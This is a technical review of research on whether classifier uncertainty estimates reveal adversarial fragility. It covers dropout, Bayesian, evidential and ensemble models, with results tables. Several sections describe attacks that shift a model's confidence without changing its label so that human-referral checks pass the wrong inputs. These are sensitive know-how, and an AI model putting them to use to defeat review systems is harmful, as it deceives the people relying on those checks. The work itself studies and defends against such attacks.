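In an experiment in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018), an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 altered 52% of an ordinary network's predictions. The average entropy was 0.45, compared with 0.06 for random noise of the same size. With changes of up to 0.2, the attack altered 97% of the predictions, but the average entropy was only 0.03, below the 0.08 for noise.

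### Dropout uncertainty under five attacks

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of dropout uncertainty in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They passed each picture through a dropout network 50 times and estimated uncertainty as the variance of the predicted probabilities. They attacked only test pictures that the network had classified correctly and counted how often the attacked copy had a higher variance than its original.

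The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps along the gradient. One version stopped as soon as the prediction was wrong, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step. The other two attacks change only a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Variance rises, MNIST | Variance rises, CIFAR-10 | Average l2 change, MNIST | Average l2 change, CIFAR-10 |
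|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, stops at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 2.62 | 0.48 |
| BIM, continues past it | 60.7% | 4.0% | 5.37 | 2.14 |
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 6.22 | 2.74 |
| Saliency map attack | 98.7% | 93.5% | 5.00 | 3.45 |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% | 4.71 | 2.70 |

The two BIM rows fit the linear rule well. If the version that stops at the boundary gives a fair estimate of the input margin, the longer version moved MNIST pictures by about 2.0 times their margin on average and CIFAR-10 pictures by about 4.5 times. Under the rule, uncertainty should rise only where that factor is below 2, which would be the case for roughly half the MNIST pictures and hardly any from CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because it uses averages and real boundaries are curved. Still, the simplest reading of the table is that the result depended mostly on where the attack stopped.

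A stricter test compares each attacked picture with the same picture after adding random noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the variance was higher on the attacked picture than on the noisy one in 83.3% of cases when BIM stopped at the boundary, and in 3.6% when it continued past it.

Even a share of 99% doesn't guarantee a good detector, because a deployed system never has the original picture. It has to compare an attacked picture with other, unaltered pictures, and the model is uncertain about some of those too. To detect attacks, Feinman and colleagues combined the variance with a density estimate, which measures how close a picture's internal features lie to those of training pictures in the predicted class. This reached AUROCs of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN.

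On CIFAR-10, the detector did best against the longer BIM attack, with an AUROC of 0.95. That attack raised the dropout variance for only 4% of pictures but lowered the density estimate for 98.8%, so the detector probably relied mostly on density there, although readers sometimes credit its results to dropout uncertainty.

For each picture, Feinman and colleagues had the dropout variance before the attack and the size of the change at which BIM first succeeded. They compared each picture with its own altered copies but did not compute a rank correlation between those two numbers, which would have directly tested whether pictures with higher dropout variance tend to need smaller changes. The closest measurements on unaltered pictures remain those of Carlini and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues, who used ensembles of separately trained networks.

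### Mutual information and ambiguous pictures

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, extended the test to four kinds of Bayesian network, one of them based on dropout. They attacked MNIST digits with FGSM and recorded the entropy, the mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of draws that predict a class other than the most common one. All three rose as the attack grew stronger.

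They rose similarly when the team added Gaussian noise. Rawat and colleagues conclude that the networks may treat attacked digits as lying far from the training data. That is plausible for a single crude step on MNIST, but an input's distance from the training data does not determine its distance from the decision boundary. A clear digit in a dense part of the data can lie closer to the boundary than a strange one.

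The choice of uncertainty estimate matters because entropy and mutual information respond differently to ambiguity. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) blended pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces a double exposure unlike any real digit. Averaging the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, produces what looks like real but ambiguous handwriting. Halfway between two digits, entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the double exposures.

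Smith and Gal count this in favour of mutual information, since an attack detector should not flag ambiguous handwriting, but it is a drawback for the hypothesis. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is close to the decision boundary, so a small change can alter its class. Entropy would flag the digit as a low-robustness input, but mutual information would not. If many inputs are fragile because they are ambiguous, mutual information could be worse than entropy at ranking unaltered inputs by robustness.

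Smith and Gal then fine-tuned a ResNet to tell cats from dogs and used 20 dropout runs per picture. Against BIM, mutual information separated attacked pictures from unaltered and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The entropy of the same predictions had an AUROC of only 0.07, because the attacked pictures nearly always had lower entropy than the others. Against a single-step attack, the AUROC was 0.56 for mutual information and 0.43 for entropy.

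The decomposition of uncertainty implies that mutual information can never exceed entropy, so an attack that drives entropy towards zero also drives mutual information towards zero. Mutual information could still be higher on the attacked pictures, producing the gap between 0.73 and 0.07, only if the other pictures had high entropy that consisted almost entirely of ambiguity. Smith and Gal suggest that they did.

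A later check of their code points to a simpler explanation. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the network's normalisation layers used statistics from the test batch, and that the program cropped the noisy pictures wrongly and applied the softmax function twice. A second softmax turns two-class probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, which distorts the gradients that an attack follows. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, uncertainty detected the attacks no better than chance, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

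### An ideal model with no confident adversarial examples

Better Bayesian inference might still succeed where dropout fails. Gal and Smith proved a theorem to that effect about an idealised model with two classes. The model outputs a probability p for class 1, which changes continuously with the input. A prediction is confident if p is above 1 − τ or below τ, with τ = 0.1, say. An adversarial example is either an input far from all the training data that still gets a confident prediction, or the result of a small change that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other.

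The theorem assumes that no training picture has two different labels, and it has two main conditions:

1. Every network in the Bayesian average gives probability 1 to the correct label of every training picture. It does the same for every version of that picture produced by a transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as a shift.
2. By continuity, each of these pictures has a ball around it within which the averaged prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, the mutual information must exceed H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probability τ. For τ = 0.1 this is 0.33.

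The proof takes two steps. Inside a ball, the prediction is confident and correct. Outside the balls,

H(p) ≥ I > H(τ)

where H(p) is the entropy of the averaged prediction and I the mutual information. An entropy above H(τ) means that p lies between τ and 1 − τ, so the prediction isn't confident. No input anywhere gets a confident wrong prediction.

The theorem excludes confidence in the wrong class but allows small input margins. Continuity guarantees that the balls exist but sets no minimum size for them. If one training picture has an input margin of 0.01 and another has a margin of 1, the ideal model still gives both a probability of 1 and a mutual information of zero. If the transformations reach every valid picture, as they must for the model to classify all of them, then every valid picture has zero uncertainty, so the model's uncertainty can't be used to rank them by input margin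 or to flag the least robust ones.

Real networks violate both conditions. Gal and Smith illustrate the first with a toy data set of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A model that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere. For photographs, nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label, and a Bayesian network that fails to ignore one of them will be needlessly uncertain about valid pictures. Real data also include ambiguous examples, which the simplest form of the proof rules out.

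Gal and Smith consider the second condition harder to meet. Uncertainty has to rise quickly enough with distance from the data, and whether it does depends on the network's design and on how well the draws represent all the plausible weights. They stress that the theorem doesn't prove that any such network exists.

To approximate the ideal, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that most researchers regard as the gold standard for small Bayesian networks. They generated 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a distribution they had built, so they could calculate how probable each image was. Mutual information from HMC correlated strongly with low image probability. An attack with changes of up to 0.1 altered 14% of the predictions, hardly more than the 10% altered by random noise. With changes of up to 0.2, the figures were 32% and 23%.

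Dropout was a poorer approximation than HMC. When Gal and Smith mapped dropout's uncertainty over a two-dimensional summary of MNIST, they found "holes", regions far from any training digit where the predictions were confident and the mutual information was near zero. HMC had no holes on the same map. Averaging several dropout networks with different starting weights filled some of them. On pictures of cats and dogs, the AUROC for detecting attacked pictures rose from 0.63 with one dropout network to 0.77 with five.

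These results concern how uncertainty behaves away from the data. Even a perfect correlation between uncertainty and image probability would not show whether, among ordinary digits, the more uncertain ones are nearer the decision boundary.

### When the attacker and the user draw different weights

Dropout and Bayesian networks also make attack distance harder to measure, because each prediction uses fresh random draws. The attacker computes a change to the input for one version of the network, but the user runs a different version on the changed input. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when a prediction withstands such an attack.

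Let x be a correctly classified input, let g_c be the predicted class's lead over class c in the user's version of the network, and let δ be the attacker's change. Write α_c for the angle between δ and the direction that reduces g_c fastest. If the scores are linear in the input, the prediction survives exactly when ||δ|| is smaller than

r_c = g_c / (||∇g_c|| · cos α_c)

for every rival class c. If the angle is 90 degrees or more, the change never reaches that rival and r_c is infinite.

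This is the first-order formula for the input margin with one extra factor. An input is harder to attack if its lead is large, the lead falls slowly with distance, and the attacker's direction poorly matches the user's version of the network. With a lead of 2, a gradient norm of 10 and an angle of 60 degrees, the attacker has to travel 0.4, although the boundary is only 0.2 away.

For curved scores, Däubener and Fischer assume that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. The prediction is then certain to survive if ||δ|| is below

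g_c / (||∇g_c|| · cos α_c + L||δ||/2)

for every rival. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the extra term makes it strict. Suppose the lead is 0.8, the first term in the denominator is 1.6 and L is 20. A change of size 0.3 passes the linear test, since 0.8/1.6 is 0.5. The stricter formula gives 0.8/4.6, or 0.17, so it guarantees nothing.

The team checked both conditions on 100 Fashion-MNIST pictures with a Bayesian network. For small changes, the share of pictures that met the linear condition was close to the share the network still classified correctly. The share that met the stricter condition fell towards zero as the changes grew. A sample of 100 is enough to show these patterns but too small to measure how well the condition sorts individual pictures.

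The angle can bias tests of the hypothesis. When the gradient varies more between draws, the attacker's direction tends to be further from the best one, so the change has to be larger. Attack distance therefore overstates the input margin most for inputs whose gradients vary most between draws. If those inputs also have high dropout uncertainty, they will look more robust than they are, and a true correlation between uncertainty and fragility will appear weaker or even reversed.

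A similar pattern appeared when Däubener and Fischer compared pairs of networks with the same design but different amounts of randomness. On CIFAR-10, a network with a dropout rate of 0.6 had a higher average standard deviation in its predictions than one with a rate of 0.3 (0.0196 against 0.0146), and it was more accurate under attack (47% against 43%). On Fashion-MNIST, the network with more variable predictions was 48% accurate under attack, and the other was 36% accurate.

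In these comparisons, networks with higher uncertainty were more robust, but within each network the uncertain pictures could still be the fragile ones. Testing this would require averaging many draws at every step of the attack, which brings the attacker's direction closer to the best one. The team confirmed that using more draws makes attacks stronger. Using 100 draws instead of 1 for the prediction barely changed accuracy under attack.

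### Evidential networks

Evidential networks avoid this difficulty because they need no random draws. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced a version in which the network outputs evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each class and sets α_k = e_k + 1. The usual uncertainty score is u = K/S, where K is the number of classes and S is the sum of the α_k.

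The training objective is the sum of the squared error of the predicted probabilities, their variance under the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty on evidence for wrong classes that is phased in over the first ten passes through the data. No term depends on the distance from the boundary, so a link between evidence and input margin would have to arise on its own. By contrast, EV-AT, a later method by Sournac and colleagues, penalises changes in the parameters under attack.

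Sensoy and colleagues report that their network withstood attacks better than Bayesian networks on two data sets. But the definition of u limits what it can detect. Every α_k is at least 1, so the K − 1 losing classes take up at least K − 1 of the sum S. If the confidence is p, this implies

u ≤ (1 − p) · K/(K − 1)

With ten classes and a confidence of 0.99, the evidential uncertainty u can't exceed 0.011. An attack that makes the model highly confident in the wrong class therefore also makes u low, even if it wasn't designed to. Mutual information has the same weakness because it can't exceed entropy, which is low when confidence is high.

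*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four models that output Dirichlet parameters. EvNet is the model of Sensoy and colleagues. PostNet adds an estimate of how common an input's features are in the training data, PriorNet also trains on pictures from another data set, and DDNet learns to imitate an ensemble. The paper estimated uncertainty with differential entropy, which measures how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is. The table shows how well differential entropy separated PGD-attacked pictures from unaltered ones on CIFAR-10, for different limits on the l2 size of the change.

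| Model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 63 | 67 | 42 | 33 | 32 | 31 |
| PriorNet | 53 | 56 | 56 | 49 | 42 | 35 |
| DDNet | 56 | 61 | 57 | 39 | 32 | 31 |
| EvNet | 48 | 47 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 43 |

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, in per cent. If the test contains as many attacked pictures as unaltered ones, a random ranking scores 50. The worst possible ranking, with every attacked picture below every unaltered one, scores 1 − ln 2, or about 31. As the attacks grow, PostNet and DDNet go from somewhat better than chance to almost the worst possible score. The geometry predicts this pattern, because small attacks leave many pictures near the boundary, while large ones push them deep into the wrong class. EvNet never detects the attacks.

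Kopetzki and colleagues also report that uncertainty stops identifying correct predictions under attack. On CIFAR-10, PostNet's score for this fell from 98.7 on unaltered pictures to 1.2 at an attack limit of 1.0. The drop exaggerates any decline in the ranking's quality. The numbers make sense only if correct predictions are the ones to find, and a random ranking then scores the percentage of predictions that are correct. A strong attack leaves almost none correct, so the score would collapse even if the ranking were just as good.

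On a table of sensor readings, however, PostNet's detection score rose from 37 to 99 as the attack's limit rose from 0.5 to 4.0. Sensor readings have no fixed range, so a large change can move them far from all the training data, where PostNet's density estimate takes effect. Kopetzki and colleagues add that density estimates work better on tables than on images. Standard adversarial training made the models' predictions more robust but didn't improve detection for any of them. The team also attacked the uncertainty estimates directly, which doesn't require changing the predicted label.

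### Bayesian networks under stronger tests

*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) shows that exact Bayesian uncertainty does not always rise on an adversarial example, a possibility the early detection results had left open. The paper tests a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty changes more smoothly than a neural network's. Every input they tried had an altered version that the classifier got wrong with a confidence of about 0.95. On average, the classifier was no more uncertain about these versions than about the originals.

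Attacks that aimed for low uncertainty as well as high confidence needed only slightly larger changes to the input. On the task of telling 3s from 8s, the average change was 0.030, compared with 0.029 for high confidence alone. Bayesian neural networks also misclassified many of the altered inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, although the inputs had been made to attack the Gaussian process. Each task had only two classes, and the Gaussian process was optimised on only 750 samples, which limits any estimate of how common such inputs are. But a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that uncertainty always rises under attack.

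Feng and colleagues made the most thorough examination, checking Smith and Gal's code as well as studies that had found Bayesian networks to stay accurate under attack. Carbone and colleagues had reported 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD for a network trained with HMC. After Feng and colleagues corrected errors in the evaluation, the accuracy was 2.2%. They don't dispute Carbone and colleagues' theory, which concerns infinitely wide networks with unlimited data.

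They then trained their own networks with HMC, dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the plausible weights. To test detection, they mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked pictures, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remainder over all rejection rates. If the network gets every unaltered picture right and every attacked one wrong, a perfect detector scores about 85% and a random one 50%. One that rejects all the unaltered pictures first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% for the extremes, which treats the accuracy curve as a straight line.)

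| Data set and method | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, PGD | Detection score, FGSM | Detection score, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 87% | 63% |
| MNIST, dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 83% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% | 76% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 93.0% | 5.4% | 75% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% | 77% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 93.5% | 5.2% | 85% | 21% |

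The FGSM results explain why early studies were optimistic. All the methods seem to detect this single-step attack well, but their scores are inflated because FGSM leaves many predictions correct. The function-space network still classified 44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so rejecting inputs at random would score 69%. Under PGD, both CIFAR-10 networks in the table come close to the worst possible score, even though the attack was designed only to change the predicted class. An ordinary, non-Bayesian CIFAR-10 network was 4.7% accurate under PGD, about the same as the Bayesian ones.

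The linear classifier would get scores near 15% under a large enough attack, even though it ranks unaltered inputs perfectly. Such scores rule out dropout and variational uncertainty as a defence against PGD, but these uncertainties, computed before any attack, could still be higher for the low-robustness inputs.

HMC is the exception, as expected from Gal and Smith's second condition. On MNIST it scored 63% under PGD and 60% under an attack that also targeted the uncertainty, so its uncertainty rose on many adversarial examples. Feng and colleagues still list it among the failures, and on Fashion-MNIST it scored 48%, no better than chance. HMC is practical only for networks with a few hundred thousand weights, so their CIFAR-10 experiments don't include it.

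## Small input changes that alter the uncertainty estimate itself

PGD and the other attacks in the Bayesian tests changed the predicted class. An attacker can also change the model's confidence without changing the class. A system that refers uncertain inputs to a person then refers the wrong ones, and monitoring the model's accuracy does not reveal the attack.

In a two-class linear classifier whose logit margin changes by 10 per unit of distance, an input with a confidence of 0.60 has a logit margin of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 and lies 0.04 from the decision boundary. An attacker can raise the confidence to 0.95, a logit margin of 2.94, by moving the input 0.25 directly away from the boundary. The predicted class stays the same, but a check that refers every prediction below 0.90 to a person now lets the input through.

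In this classifier the altered input really is more robust, since it now lies 0.29 from the boundary. Its confidence describes the input the model received but no longer describes the original. In a curved network, confidence can be wrong about the altered input too. A change δ that keeps the class can alter the input margin by at most its own size:

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ||δ||

Confidence has no such limit. Suppose it climbs from 0.60 to 0.95 over a distance of 0.01 near this input. The altered input is then at most 0.05 from the boundary, so the model is confident about a fragile input. The link between confidence and input margin is a statistical regularity in the pictures that the data source supplies, and an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

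### The same accuracy with the ranking reversed

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made small changes to the inputs of ImageNet classifiers to lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones. If a change would alter the predicted class, their attack halves the change and tries again, so accuracy stays the same.

They measured the damage with the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, starting with those it is most confident about, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a risk of about 5% at full coverage and about 0.5% at 80% coverage, because most of its errors are among the fifth of inputs it is least confident about. The area under the curve is the average risk over all coverages. If the overall error rate is e, a random order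 gives an area of e. In the worst order, all the errors come first, so the risk is 1 up to a coverage of e and e/c at any larger coverage c, which gives an area of e(1 − ln e).

The table gives the area as a percentage for an attacker with full access to the network. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last two columns are derived from the error rates.

| Uncertainty estimate | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.0005 | Changes up to 0.005 | Random order | Worst order |
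|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, confidence | 7.0 | 26.9 | 55.5 | 24.0 | 58.2 |
| Ensemble of 5 ResNet-50s | 6.4 | 15.5 | 52.3 | 22.4 | 55.9 |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNet-50s | 6.3 | 13.4 | 51.1 | 22.2 | 55.6 |
| MobileNetV2, confidence | 9.0 | 37.7 | 62.5 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout entropy | 9.5 | 34.3 | 62.3 | 28.2 | 63.8 |
| MobileNetV2, dropout variance | 12.0 | 37.1 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 64.1 |

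Changes of up to 0.005 made every uncertainty estimate rank the predictions in close to the worst possible order. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, 78% of all predictions were right, but nearly all of the 20% most confident ones were wrong. Ensembles helped against the smaller changes but hardly at all against the larger ones. Dropout made little difference.

The smaller attack is less practical because saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase its change of 0.0005, which is about an eighth of one brightness step. A change of 0.005 rounds to one full step and would survive.

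Attackers without access to the network can build the changes on other networks, but the changes must be larger. With changes of up to 0.05 built on ten ResNet-50s, the area for EfficientNet-B0 rose from 6.9% to 30.1%, worse than ranking predictions at random. Attackers also have to know which predictions are wrong, although Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some don't need to. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans can raise confidence in every approval.

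The study measured errors but not input margins. Many of the changes were larger than the typical input margin of an ordinary network, which Yan and Weng put below 0.001 for a ResNet-18, so some of the wrong predictions may have become robust as well as confident. The experiment shows that confidence stops identifying errors, but it does not show how often confidence fails to track the margin of the altered picture.

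### Raising confidence takes more work than lowering it

In a referral system, an attack that raises confidence lets fragile or wrong predictions through, while one that lowers it sends reviewers many safe ones. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, counted the queries each attack needs when the attacker can only query the model. They chose CIFAR-100 pictures with a confidence near 0.9 and tried to move it by 0.1. Lowering it took an average of 8.5 queries on a ResNet and 20 on a vision transformer, while raising it took 36.5 and 884.

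The shape of the softmax function explains part of this. With two classes, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the logit margin by 0.81, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the margin by 2.40. From a starting confidence of 0.8, the two changes in margin are closer in size (0.54 and 0.81), and so were the ResNet's query counts (6.5 and 9.8). The transformer's 44-fold gap is too large for the softmax's shape alone to explain.

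Neither raising nor lowering a model's confidence is hard enough to protect the model. Obadinma and colleagues lowered the ResNet's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.47 with about 74 queries per picture, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. Existing attack detectors also did worse on these attacks than on ordinary ones. SpectralDefense, for example, detected ordinary query-based attacks on CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 1.00, but its AUROC was only 0.52 for the version that raises confidence. It still reached 0.94 when the attacker used the network's gradients.

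The strongest defence overall in their comparison raises low confidence scores after the model makes its prediction. This reduces the calibration error because most predictions are correct and should have high confidence. But the new score depends only on the old one, so the method cannot separate an attacked picture from an ordinary one with the same confidence, and it doesn't repair a referral system's ranking.

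### Other estimators and other tasks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, define attacks that raise uncertainty and attacks that lower it, but their experiments only lower it. They tested dropout, ensembles and DUQ, a method that measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of the nearest class, and all were vulnerable. Raising the model's confidence in the class it already predicted generally lowered uncertainty more than minimising the variance directly. This makes sense because higher confidence by itself lowers the variance of the probabilities.

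In a test that mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with CIFAR-100 pictures, which the networks had not been trained on, the attack lowered uncertainty on the CIFAR-100 pictures. With large enough changes, the system began to reject CIFAR-10 pictures first.

Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust method, while Galil and El-Yaniv found them more resilient than single networks, but the two studies measured different things. Ledda and colleagues measured variance, which input changes of up to 8/255 reduced to about 10⁻⁶ for the ensemble and about 10⁻⁴ for a dropout network. Both values may be far below any threshold a user would set, in which case the difference has no practical effect. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the effect on the ranking, which is more relevant to referral.

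For segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, minimising the variance left high uncertainty along the edges of objects. Pushing the whole image towards a single class, usually the background, also removed the uncertainty at the edges, but this attack changes the labels by erasing objects from the predicted map.

Later work extends the problem to other models. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shifts the predictive entropy of a small Bayesian network on MNIST, and *The Confidence Trap* (2026) develops attacks that leave the label unchanged in networks that classify the nodes of a graph. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that changes of 8/255 to an image can reverse the meaning of a model's confidence while its answer stays the same. Checking the answer with a separate model helped only when the attacker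 couldn't also reach that model.

### The uncertainty span

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that adversarial training already protects uncertainty, without a special defence. Their measure is the uncertainty span, the range of entropy that an attacker can reach within a budget ε:

span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ), each over all ||δ|| ≤ ε

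H(x) is the entropy of the prediction for x. If an attacker can move the predicted probability of one of two classes anywhere between 0.60 and 0.95, the span is the highest entropy minus the lowest, 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47. The definition of the span allows the predicted class to change. With two classes, the highest entropy reaches its maximum, ln 2, exactly for the low-robustness inputs. Measuring the span requires an attack, so it is a way to assess a network rather than a quick flag.

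The theory covers two classes, A and B, and unlimited training data. For a given input, let z be the true probability of A and α the probability that the network outputs. Ordinary training reaches its lowest loss at α = z. In adversarial training, suppose the attacker can always take β off the probability of the correct label. The expected loss is then

−z ln(α − β) − (1 − z) ln(1 − α − β)

Setting its derivative to zero gives

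α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the best output is 0.77, and the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.54. Adversarial training therefore makes the network less confident. Ledda and colleagues infer that the range of entropy an attacker can produce narrows at both ends. Fewer inputs can reach the boundary, which lowers the upper end, and an attacker who wants low entropy has to start from a higher value.

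The argument depends on several strong assumptions. It treats β as a constant, although an attacker usually has less effect on a probability close to 1. The logarithms also require β to be below 0.5. Finally, the argument needs ambiguous labels, and many photographs have one clear label. If z is exactly 1, the second term disappears and the loss is lowest at α = 1, so confidence doesn't fall. Ledda and colleagues call the theory a compass for further research.

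A narrower span also doesn't necessarily mean better protection. If an attacker can move an input's logit margin between 1 and 5, the span is 0.54. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the span to 0.03 but doesn't change the input margins or the attacker's ability to reorder two-class predictions.

### How much adversarial training helps

Ledda and colleagues measured spans for 15 CIFAR-10 networks and 8 ImageNet networks from RobustBench, using 8,000 test images per data set and budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. The table shows a selection, and its last column gives underconfidence (accuracy minus average confidence, in percentage points) after an attack that lowers uncertainty.

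| Network | Robust accuracy | Mean span | Underconfidence | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | 52% | 0.34 | 39 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 68% | 0.35 | 32 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 49% | 0.82 | 9 | −6 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 64% | 0.92 | 15 | 4 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58% | 1.35 | 16 | 2 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 29% | 2.27 | 6 | −20 |

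Entropy can reach at most 2.30 on CIFAR-10 and 6.91 on ImageNet, so these spans cover 15% to 40% of the range. One CIFAR-10 network had a span of only 0.15, but the team marks that result as unreliable because the network's design makes gradients misleading. Xu and colleagues' network has the widest span on CIFAR-10 and is one of the two networks whose logit margins Ngnawé and colleagues found to track attack distance poorly.

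Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have narrower spans, but only slightly. The network in the first row has one of the narrowest spans despite a robust accuracy of 52%, and is the most underconfident. Its narrow span may come partly from a small logit scale.

The RobustBench experiment had no ordinarily trained networks for comparison. For the version published in *Pattern Recognition*, Ledda and colleagues added one such comparison, on segmentation. With a budget of 8/255, the mean span was 2.64 for an ordinarily trained network, close to the maximum of 3.04, and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one. The two networks also have different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference.

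Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner comparison in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. They trained the same model designs with and without attacks, and allowed only input changes that kept the predicted class the same. The table gives calibration error in percentage points before an attack and under the most damaging of four attacks.

| Data set and budget | Training | Before attack | Under attack |
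|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Ordinary | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | Adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |

The attacker has much less influence on the adversarially trained networks, which supports Ledda and colleagues' claim. But on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network is worse calibrated before the attack than the ordinary network is under attack.

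Galil and El-Yaniv concluded that adversarial training gave no significant benefit, after testing an EfficientNet-B0 trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary image recognition. However, their figures show a benefit when the input changes were very small. With changes of up to 0.0005, the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) was 14.5%, against 29.2% for the ordinary network. With changes of up to 0.005, the benefit disappeared (57.0% against 55.3%). One AdvProp network is weak evidence about the more robust models in RobustBench.

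Unlike calibration, ranking depends only on the order of the uncertainty estimates. An attacker can reverse the order of two inputs if the ranges of entropy reachable from them overlap. In Cui and colleagues' network, these ranges span 0.35 on average, and the entropies of unaltered pictures are spread fairly evenly between 0.6 and 1.8. Pictures near opposite ends of that spread will usually keep their order under attack, while those with similar entropies may not. Adversarial training can therefore protect a referral system from large reversals, but it can't protect the exact order near the referral threshold. Risk-coverage curves under these attacks would measure the protection directly, but nobody has yet reported them for the RobustBench networks.

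Prediction sets have a similar trade-off. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, if new inputs resemble the calibration data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can violate this condition and make the sets miss the true class or grow too large to be useful. Adversarially training the underlying model is a natural defence, but it enlarges the sets even for unaltered inputs.

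### Guarantees for the confidence score

Randomised smoothing gives a firmer guarantee. Kumar and colleagues' certificate limits how far a change can lower a smoothed classifier's average score, and the same reasoning limits how far a change can raise it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general principle: smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function, and the worst-case upper limit depends only on that average at the input. For an average score s and a change of l2 size R, the limit is

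Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + R/σ)

With σ = 0.25, raising a score from 0.60 to 0.95 takes an l2 change of at least 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.253) = 0.35. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an l2 change five times as large, so the guarantee covers only small attacks.

Emde and colleagues use such limits to bound the reliability of a whole set of predictions. Suppose the confidence of prediction n must stay between l_n and u_n, and its class can't change. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 or 0. Its worst value is

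(1/N) · [Σ (1 − l_n)² over correct predictions + Σ u_n² over wrong ones]

A correct prediction with limits of 0.70 and 0.95 adds at most 0.09 to the sum, and a wrong one with the same limits adds up to 0.90. The worst calibration error is harder to find, because predictions can move between confidence buckets. Emde and colleagues search for it numerically, so their result is an estimate and not a guarantee. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the estimated worst error was 11% at a radius of 0.05, 28% at 0.2 and 49% at 0.5. Further training on attacks against calibration lowered the error at 0.5 to 41% but barely changed it at the two smaller radii, and on ImageNet the gains were only 1–2%.

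A referral system can account for the limit when setting its threshold. Suppose it must catch every input whose original score was below 0.60, even after a change of up to 0.1. With σ = 0.25, it has to refer every input it receives with a score below Φ(0.253 + 0.4) = 0.74. Reviewers then also see all the unaltered inputs with scores between 0.60 and 0.74. Each score also requires many noisy runs of the network.

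Smoothing also rules out the steep case from the two-class example. An average score of 0.95 guarantees the smoothed classifier an input margin of at least 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41, whether or not someone has altered the input. Apart from sampling error, no attacker can make a fragile input score that high. But an attacker who starts from a misclassified picture and can change it enough can still give the wrong answer a high score and a wide margin, so that it passes the check.
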